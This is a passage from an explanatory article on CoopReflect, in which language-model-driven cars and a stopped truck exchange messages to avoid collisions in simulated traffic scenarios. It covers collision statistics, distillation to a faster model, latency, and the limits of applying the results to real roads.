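| Overtaking, hidden oncoming car | 93.3% | 91.1% | 87.8% | 63.3% | 1.1% |
| Hidden car runs a red light | 93.3% | 60.0% | 94.4% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Left turn, hidden oncoming car | 93.3% | 85.6% | 76.7% | 51.1% | 6.7% |
| Overtaking by agreement | 89.9% | 87.8% | 32.8% | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| Highway merge | 100% | 67.2% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Highway exit | 33.3% | 53.3% | 32.8% | 53.9% | 18.3% |

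The value of messages is clearest in the red-light scenario, where a truck blocks the cars' view. Silent cars that learned from their own failures still collided in 94.4% of runs, because practice did not help them detect what was behind the truck. With messages and joint discussion, there were no collisions in 90 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. In the highway merge, silent practice cut collisions from 100% to 15.0% of runs, so most of the improvement did not require messages.

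### Why talking can be worse than silence

In the highway exit scenario, untrained cars collided more often when they could exchange messages (53.3%) than when they could not (33.3%). Cars that learned alone also did worse with messages than without them in all three scenarios that required an agreement.

In the failures Cui and colleagues saw, some messages did not tell the other vehicle what it needed to know, while others made sense but the receiving vehicle did not act on them. A car that offers to make room and then holds its speed can be more dangerous than one that sends no message, because another car may move into the expected gap. The researchers suspect that cars learning separately added confusing messages instead of useful ones, but they did not test this directly.

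Joint discussion helped because it settled both what each vehicle should say and how the other should respond. The models also had trouble interpreting their own long messages, and some eventually agreed on short signals such as "hold" and "go". In the highway exit, however, results varied widely between training runs, and the discussions sometimes missed the flaws in a bad strategy.

### What the stopped truck contributes

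The truck in the first three scenarios is a third agent. It has no destination and earns no reward of its own, but the training counts the other vehicle's success as a success for the group, so the truck can learn to send useful warnings.

In the red-light scenario, a truck waiting to turn left can see a car that is about to run the light. It reports that car's speed and position and tells the car with the green light to stay where it is. The truck repeats the warning every few seconds and announces when the danger has passed.

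The models learned a rule for overtaking that would also help with the courtesy stop described earlier. The truck watches the oncoming lane and reports to the other car, which pulls out only if both the truck's report and its own sensors show that the lane is clear.

In the left turn, the truck tells the oncoming car to yield and advises the turning car to wait until the oncoming driver has acknowledged. The rule is safe if the oncoming car has no radio, because the turning car keeps waiting when it receives no acknowledgement. The wait can be long if the truck keeps reporting cars that cannot reply.

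### From ten seconds to half a second

The language models took about 10 s of real time for each decision, while the simulation advanced only half a second. A car at 15 m/s travels 150 m in 10 s, so the original system could not drive on a road.

Cui and colleagues therefore used distillation, training a much smaller language model to copy the decisions from successful runs without writing out the reasoning. The smaller model took 0.14 to 0.45 s per decision on a powerful graphics processor, and a single version handled all six scenarios. Its collision rate was zero in four of them, 3.3% in the highway exit and 10.0% in overtaking by agreement.

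Decisions took longest in the three scenarios with a hidden vehicle, at 0.38 to 0.45 s, because the warnings were longer. A warning also involves two decisions, one by the truck and one by the car that receives it. Together they take about 0.8 s, and a car at 15 m/s travels 12 m in that time. CooperDrive, which sends positions and speeds instead of sentences, was about nine times as fast.

The small model was also too cautious. When the oncoming lane was safe, it overtook the stopped truck in only 14.4% of runs, while the larger models that had learned together did so in 98.9%. The small model's low collision rate in the dangerous version may therefore be partly due to a general tendency not to move.

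Messages for human drivers would have to be much shorter. The average message in the left turn was 298 bytes, or roughly 50 words, which would take about 20 seconds to read aloud. The researchers did not test the system with people.

### From simulation to real roads

CoopReflect's main scenarios make a collision likely, as did the earlier tests of AutoCast and Coopernaut, so the 93.3% collision rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. In safe versions of the same three hidden-vehicle scenarios, even untrained cars that did not communicate had no collisions.

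How much a warning helps overall depends on how often the dangerous version of the turn occurs. Suppose it occurs in one left turn out of every 10,000. Cutting the collision rate from 93.3% to 6.7% would then prevent about nine crashes per 100,000 turns. If false warnings made cars brake suddenly and caused nine rear-end collisions over the same number of turns, the total would not change. There could still be a benefit, because side impacts are usually more serious, but tests need to include many ordinary turns to measure how often false warnings cause crashes.

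Talking gave less impressive results in a version of the highway scenarios with random starting positions. In the merge, talking cars that had learned together collided in 24.4% of runs, while silent cars that stored corrected examples of their own mistakes collided in 8.9%. The results varied so much between training runs that the order could change in a larger test, but they give no reason to expect that talking always helps.

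Other traffic in CoopReflect follows a script, so a driver who runs a red light doesn't react to the other cars, although a real driver might brake or swerve. The tests also leave out much of the risk of obeying a warning. In one published example, the car with the green light is already stopped when the warning arrives, so it only has to wait. A car approaching the green light at full speed would have to brake, and a human driver close behind might hit it.

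The software in these studies also receives far better information about its surroundings than a real car would. CoopReflect's models get written descriptions directly from the simulator, with distances to the centimetre, and Toghi and colleagues' cars get the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. On a real road, position errors like those in the CooperDrive tests would make some warnings wrong, and a truck that mistakenly reports an empty road could send another driver into a T-bone collision. The simplified input also makes CoopReflect hard to compare with Coopernaut, which works from laser scans.

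The least tested assumption is that the cooperating cars have trained together. Toghi and colleagues give every automated car the same software, and CoopReflect's models agree on a strategy before the test. Cars from different companies would meet without such preparation. One might wait when it receives no message, while another might take the silence to mean that the road is clear.

Vinitsky and colleagues mixed cars from different training runs in Nocturne and found no sign that they were incompatible. But those cars sent no messages and were not yet skilled enough to have developed complex ways of cooperating. Standard messages with fixed meanings, like the request and confirmation that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues use for lane changes, would remove some of the ambiguity. Each company would still have to train its cars to respond to these messages in ways that other companies' cars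 can predict.
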